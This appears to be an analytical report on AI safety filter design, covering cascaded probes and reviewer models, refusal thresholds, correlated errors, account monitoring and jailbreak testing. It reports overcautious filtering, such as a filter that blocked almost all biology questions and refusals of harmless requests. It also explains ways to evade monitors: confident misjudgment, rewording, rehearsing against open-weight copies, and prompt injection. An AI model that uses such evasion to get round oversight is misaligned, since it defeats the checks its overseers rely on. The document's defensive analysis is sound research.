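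As in a cascade, every exchange goes through the first stage, and only escalated ones go on to the second. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage. It needed a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. The table compares four systems. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

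| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One model checks both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The newest system clearly costs less to run, but it is less certain to be safer. The last figure comes from a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If the newest system were only as safe as the one in the row above, testers would have had roughly a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. These are rough estimates, because testers build on their earlier attempts.

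Google's version, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), has two thresholds. The probe's decision is final when its score is very low or very high, and a language model handles the scores in between. This is a review band with a model as the reviewer. It avoids running the language model on obvious cases, but the language model can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes.

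OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes a two-stage safety system. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained as a reviewer compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A student's virology homework will therefore often reach the reviewer, which has to distinguish it from a request for help making a weapon.

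### Refusing or switching models

A filter can also send a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that on most interfaces an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's filter flags. Opus has its own safeguards, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it makes a false positive less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. Suppose a missed harmful request counts as a loss of 1,000 and a needless refusal as a loss of 1. To minimize expected loss, the gate should act when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. If an honest user who gets the weaker model's answer loses only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.02%.

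Anthropic deliberately uses a wide safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. The remaining share, up to 5%, is high compared with the 0.05% of exchanges flagged in the earlier trial. Sessions can contain many exchanges, but at a rate of 0.05%, a session of 20 exchanges would have only a 1% chance of a flag.

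A test of OpenAI's safeguards by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, shows the same trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 biology requests is harmful. At these rates, the change would stop 167 more harmful requests per million and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones, or 221 for each extra harmful request stopped. The change is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is more than 221 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It is surely worthwhile for requests for help with a biological weapon, but it may not be for vague questions about toxins.

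### When the reviewer is a language model

Flooding a model reviewer is harder than flooding a human team. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's two-stage system adds about 1% to computation. Nearly all of that goes to checking the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates. Even if attackers got every exchange escalated, the added computation would rise only to about 18%, and no backlog would form as long as Anthropic had enough computers. OpenAI uses people to review some accounts, though, and their queue can still fill up.

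A language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge, which a filter that counts words can't do. Attacks that exploit this are called *prompt injection*. In OpenAI's tests of Astra as an assistant, it resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 98% against its predecessor. A small reviewer model might do worse than Astra, or better if its maker had trained it specifically for the job. A probe doesn't follow instructions, though wording can still change the numbers it measures.

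Rewording can fool a model reviewer even without hidden instructions, as it did with most of the harmful posts in EvoHarmBench. Companies report better results on their own tests. OpenAI says its system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 got the highest possible score on its coverage test. This is encouraging, but the test can no longer reveal the filter's weaknesses.

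Relying on a reviewer's confidence is no safer. The bordered images in the cascade attack made a small model unsure of its answers. An attacker trying to get past a safety gate instead wants the reviewer to confidently judge a harmful item harmless, because a gate that escalates only uncertain cases will then pass it.

The wording of the rules also affects what a filter catches. OpenAI's reviewer sorts responses into categories, so the definitions of those categories act partly as a threshold. Anthropic trains its filters on a written set of rules, and when Fable 5 launched, its filter blocked almost all biology questions. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic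 also says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful requests and research that could serve either good or harmful ends, which is a much less precise claim than the 85% figure.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one can block a request. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% get through. If they miss the same requests, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing. For any number of independent checks,

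*share caught* = 1 − the product of the shares that each check misses

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) combines several detectors of uncertainty in language models and uses this formula as an approximation when the detectors depend only weakly on one another.

If the second check instead sees only what the first has flagged, it can't correct the first check's misses, so a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. The table assumes that each check misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

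| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed, independent errors | Harmful requests missed, same errors | Harmless requests blocked, independent errors | Harmless requests blocked, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 1% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Both checks must flag | 19% | 10% | 0.04% | 2% |

Two-stage filters therefore save honest users from many false positives, but their first stage must miss very few attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their earlier two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Most companies also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. The model can then stop a request that the filter misses, so the first row applies to the model and the filter together.

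OpenAI's published detection rates suggest that errors on prompts and errors on responses can overlap heavily. The company gives one rate for prompts and one for responses, along with an "overall" rate that it doesn't define. In the table, we assume that "overall" means catching the prompt, the response or both, and that all three rates cover the same conversations.

| Subject | Prompts missed | Responses missed | Both missed, if errors were independent | Missed overall |
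|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

On this reading, the system also missed the prompt in 96% of the cybersecurity conversations where it missed the response, so checking the prompt as well barely helped. This isn't surprising, because an ambiguous request often gets an ambiguous answer, and similar models judge both.

OpenAI trains the main model's refusals separately from its filters to "decorrelate" them. Using a different kind of evidence may help more. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe, which reads a model's internal activations, and found that its scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The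 probe's scores differed in this way even though it was trained on labels from another Claude-based classifier.

When the system averages the scores, one check's score can outweigh the other's. Suppose the probe estimates a 95% chance of harm and the second model estimates 27%. Averaging the log-odds with Anthropic's weights gives a combined chance of 76%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would refuse an exchange that the second model alone would pass.

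The measurement may still overstate how independent the two parts are, because the jailbreak attempts came from a fixed collection and weren't aimed at the probe. An attacker who can test against the combined system will look for requests that get past both parts. Having several routers vote, for example, did almost nothing to stop attacks.

Shared errors can also distort tests of a filter. To measure how often Fable 5.1's filter blocks legitimate security work, Anthropic used another language model to classify which sessions were purely defensive. If the filter and this grader both misclassify a kind of attack as defence, the test counts a missed attack as a correct decision. Experts could help reveal such errors by checking a random sample of the grader's decisions, including those that match the filter's.

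### Watching accounts

A filter that judges one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking steps, much as a payment limit can miss a large theft split into small purchases. OpenAI therefore considers risk across whole operations, including steps spread over several conversations or accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days and uses it only for safety purposes, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 With Guardrails for Cybersecurity and Biology* (2026). This lets investigators search past exchanges, but users lose some privacy.

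When an account reaches a defined level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to some capabilities or ban it. The threshold for refusing a request also depends on the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and that the monitoring of those accounts takes in more context.

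These measures make searching for a jailbreak take much more time or many more accounts. In the tests of Anthropic's newest system, the first serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace of about 114 an hour. If the filter flagged half of them and the company suspended accounts after ten flags, the search would use up about 170 accounts. A limit of 50 requests a day would stretch the search to 68 days on a single account, long enough for the company to retrain the filter.

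*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Anthropic also charges for some requests, including biology ones, that its filter blocks before any answer appears. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point, and it limits the charge to categories with its lowest false positive rates. This puts a price on flagged probes, as in the formula from Debenedetti and colleagues, though losing an account would probably deter most attackers more than paying for a refusal.

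Counting flags by account also protects most honest users from occasional errors. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, and the company reviews any account with seven flags in a month. A user with 2,000 exchanges a month would get one false flag on average, and only about 80 in a million such users would reach seven by chance. But some users get more false flags than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of a virologist's 2,000 exchanges, the virologist would get about 20 flags a month.

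Companies offer such users different rules if they prove their identity. Astra completed 92% of test requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access, which is for approved security work, and 2.4% without it. Such access removes many false positives, but it makes an approved account worth stealing, much as a long, clean payment history makes a bank account useful to a thief. OpenAI requires extra account security for individual members.

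When a business builds on a company's model, thousands of people may use the model through one account, and suspending that account to stop one abuser would cut off everyone else. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that it can act against the abuser alone. The identifier is optional, and it helps only if the business can tell its own users apart.

### Fixing known jailbreaks

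Companies can also respond quickly to jailbreaks that testers report. In one of OpenAI's tests, the best universal jailbreak from an automated search worked on 10% of a set of security tasks before the company improved its safeguards and on none afterwards. As with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, updating the defence can stop a known attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see details of the safeguards that ordinary attackers can't, so an outsider would probably take longer.

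There is better evidence that training can help against unfamiliar attacks. Without a filter, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the requests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The comparison still favours Astra, because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models.

### Testing in private

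Account limits and rapid fixes work only if people have to use the company's service. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model. The person running it chooses whether to use a safety filter, has no account to lose, and can keep an old copy after the developer releases a safer version. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can test those refusals as often as they like and retrain the model to weaken them.

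People can also use open-weight filters to prepare attacks on a hosted service. OpenAI describes its reviewer as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model it has released for anyone to download. As with the triggers that attackers prepared on one router and used on another, an attack that works on the downloaded model may not work on the hosted one.

Even modest similarity between an attacker's private copy and the live gate could undermine account limits. Suppose one in five requests that pass the copy also pass the gate. The attacker would need five live attempts on average, and would have about an 89% chance of succeeding before the tenth flag. A search that would have used up 170 accounts might then need only one or two.

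Probes are harder to copy when the main model is closed. They score the model's internal activations, which never leave the company's computers. An outsider can't see these activations, just as a card thief can't see the cardholder's payment history, so downloading a similar reviewer doesn't let them test attacks on the probe.
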